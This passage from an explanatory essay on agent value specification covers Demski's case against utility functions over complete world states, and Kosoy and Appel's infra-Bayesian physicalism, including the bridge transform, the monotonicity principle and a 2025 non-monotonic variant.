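*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) questions whether utilities should be assigned to complete states at all. Demski calls the usual view reductive utility, which treats each possible world as a complete physical configuration and the utility function as a computable function of such worlds. Under this view, a change in the agent's theory of physics replaces every possible input to the function.

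Demski's alternative is the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to propositions, such as "the lump is diamond". The framework doesn't require complete worlds, and its axioms even assume that one can always make a proposition more specific. It treats tables and quarks the same way, because the agent infers both from its experience.

The utilities still have to be consistent with one another. If propositions A and B cannot both be true, then

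V(A or B) = [ P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B) ] / [ P(A) + P(B) ],

where P is probability and V is utility. An agent that learns nuclear physics gains propositions about nuclei and keeps the ones it had. "The lump is diamond" can still have a utility of 10, and there is no set of ultimate states to revalue.

But the agent's plans will now involve arrangements of nuclei, so it needs utilities for propositions about them. Let s be a new proposition, and let t stand for each of the old ones, "diamond", "graphite" and "no carbon". The consistency condition gives

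V(s) = Σₜ P(t | s) · V(t and s).

If the new details make no difference to value, V(t and s) equals V(t). The formula is then the translated utility with P(t | s) in place of φ(t | s), so the framework replaces φ with a set of beliefs about how new propositions bear on old ones. The formula again gives 8.2 for the disordered lattice in the first example of a stochastic map.

This lets the agent be uncertain about the connection between old and new propositions, revise it as it would any other belief, and work it out one proposition at a time. But beliefs don't help in cases like the chimpanzee's, where the agent already knows the facts and only has to decide what to value.

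The framework also doesn't determine whether the new details affect value. With the isotopes in their natural proportions, a utility of 10 for diamond could again come from assigning 10 to both kinds, or about 10.1 to carbon-12 diamond and zero to carbon-13 diamond. If the agent later expects equal amounts of each, "The lump is diamond" is still worth 10 under the first assignment but only about 5.05 under the second. The programmers could therefore fix the utility of every old proposition and still leave the agent's later preferences open.

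Demski also argues that the framework allows goals that no program could compute from a complete world. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads an endless record of days without a press can never report −10, because a press might still come. The agent can still estimate the utility from its beliefs. If it assigns a probability of 1/4 to first pressing the button on day one, 1/8 to day two, and so on, with 1/2 for never, its expected utility starts at 0. It falls to −3.3 after one day without a press and to −6 after two.

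A reviewer of the essay replied that some simple rules for when the button gets pressed make even such estimates uncomputable. The reviewer agreed that changes of model were a real problem but thought the framework offered only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their utilities, and then prove something useful about the resulting agent. Demski hoped to build on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted, but the reviewer thought he had not shown that this would work.

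### Why attach no map to a physical theory?

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel considered giving every physical theory its own map to the terms in which the agent's values are defined. They rejected the idea because of how it would interact with the agent's preference for simple theories.

The argument starts with agents such as AIXI, whose theories have to predict sensor readings. The laws of physics don't include cameras, so each theory also needs a bridge rule, which translates physical states into readings. Once a theory has this rule, adding a law that refers to the agent's own readings makes it only slightly longer. Ordinary physics is then only slightly simpler than a theory in which some constant of nature changes whenever all the camera's pixels go black. The agent would have to take seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over its camera changes the laws of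 physics.

A state map can cause the same trouble. If every theory includes a map from physics to paperclips, then a law under which a constant of nature doubles when all paperclips are red also adds little complexity. Kosoy and Appel describe another danger, in which a second agent simulates our world and writes the facts that our agent values directly into the basic physics of its own universe. The hypothesis that we live in that simulation would then need a much simpler map than the true hypothesis does, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses could become confident that we live in the simulation.

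This is a serious problem for any agent that treats a theory and its map as one hypothesis and favours the simplest combination. It is less of a problem for de Blanc's method, which calculates φ from two finished models and doesn't use φ to decide which model to believe.

### Valuing computations

Kosoy and Appel instead define value over computations, meaning programs and their outputs. Each hypothesis can describe physics with its own set of states, but all hypotheses refer to the same programs. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and what the programs output. For example, it might connect the number on a calculator's screen with the answer to 7 × 9. A procedure called the bridge transform uses these connections to determine which programs the universe is running.

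In episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explained that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1. Under the agent's hypothesis, a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
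| If the output is 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.3, which is how much the two distributions overlap. The universe therefore runs the program with probability at least 0.7. If the lamp always showed the output, there would be no overlap and the probability would be 1. If the output had no effect on the lamp, the overlap would be complete and the lower limit would be 0.

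This comparison makes sense only if the agent treats both outputs as possible. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of uncertainty that Kosoy and Appel use, allows this. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and it judges each plan by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

The same test lets the agent find itself in a physical theory without a bridge rule. To check whether a theory predicts that the agent will see a red room, the agent considers its own source code with "red room" as the input. If the physical world would differ depending on which hand that program chose to raise, the universe runs the program on that input, and the theory predicts the red room.

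At the end, the agent discards the physical states and keeps only the conclusions about programs. The utility function is defined over those programs and their outputs. A theory of atoms and a theory of quantum fields both lead to beliefs about the same programs, so the agent can change its theory of physics without changing what its goal is about.

Kosoy and Appel also proved that if a finer description of the world agrees with a coarser one, switching to it can strengthen the conclusions about which programs are running but never weaken them. For example, if the finer model adds an indicator light that always shows the program's output, the probability that the program is running rises from at least 0.7 to 1. If it adds only the colour of the lamp, which has nothing to do with any program, the conclusions don't change.

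### What the designers still have to supply

The bridge transform removes the need for a map from each new model to the previous one, but the agent still has to learn how programs and physics are connected. The designers also have to choose which programs matter. For a diamond maximizer, Kosoy and Appel suggest programs that simulate the physics in which the designers define diamond, which could be classical chemistry or quantum mechanics. The two definitions might agree in our universe but disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition.

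The agent then checks whether the universe runs the simulation for some history that contains diamond. Kosoy and Appel note that the universe may not run the relevant programs. This can happen if the designers' physics made false predictions. If it was only incomplete, the designers can leave the missing parts unspecified. A program that simulates a four-cell corridor, for instance, does not reproduce the behaviour of a five-cell corridor. False predictions, which ruled out most exact state maps, are therefore an obstacle here too. Kosoy and Appel do not resolve how to handle a definition of diamond that depends on a theory with random events.

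An agent whose values are defined over computations cannot distinguish a thing from a simulation of it, so a diamond maximizer would accept a computer simulation of a universe full of diamond. This is a serious defect for designers who want actual diamond. Filan asked whether an agent could want chairs if classical physics is true and sofas if quantum physics is. Kosoy replied that in a sense it could not, because the agent cares which computations are running and not what they are running on. She said that some people might find this objectionable and others liberating.

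### Goals that can only ask for more

Another drawback is that the bridge transform gives only lower limits on which programs are running. However closely the agent examines the world, more programs might be running at some finer level of detail, so it can never be sure that a program is not running. The agent also judges plans by their worst case. If it wanted a program not to run, the worst case under every plan would be that the program runs anyway. Its utility function can therefore reward it for having more programs running, but never for having fewer.

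Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. An agent that follows it can't prefer that a computation amounting to a person's suffering should stop, and a selfish agent has to treat its own death as the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, because people can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. They suggest several responses, including accepting the principle. They argue that an AI system with such values would probably do nearly what its user wanted in most situations. It could go wrong when it had to choose between the destruction of everything and an even worse future.

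*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform. This transform assumes that the universe runs only what the hypothesis requires, whereas the original leaves open that any program might be running. In the lamp example, the conservative transform gives a probability of exactly 0.7 instead of at least 0.7. An agent can then be confident that some programs are not running, and its goal can include preventing them from running.

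But this gives up the guarantee about finer models. If the agent learns of the indicator light, the probability jumps to 1, which the conservative transform had ruled out. The article gives a simpler example, with one possible physical state and two possible results for a computation. If the agent knows nothing about how the state and the results are related, the conservative transform implies that the universe is not running the computation. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to one result, the transform implies that the universe is running the computation.

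Kosoy and Appel had considered a change of this kind and expected it to interfere with learning. It is still unclear whether it does, because nobody has proved limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns. The 2025 article calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap.
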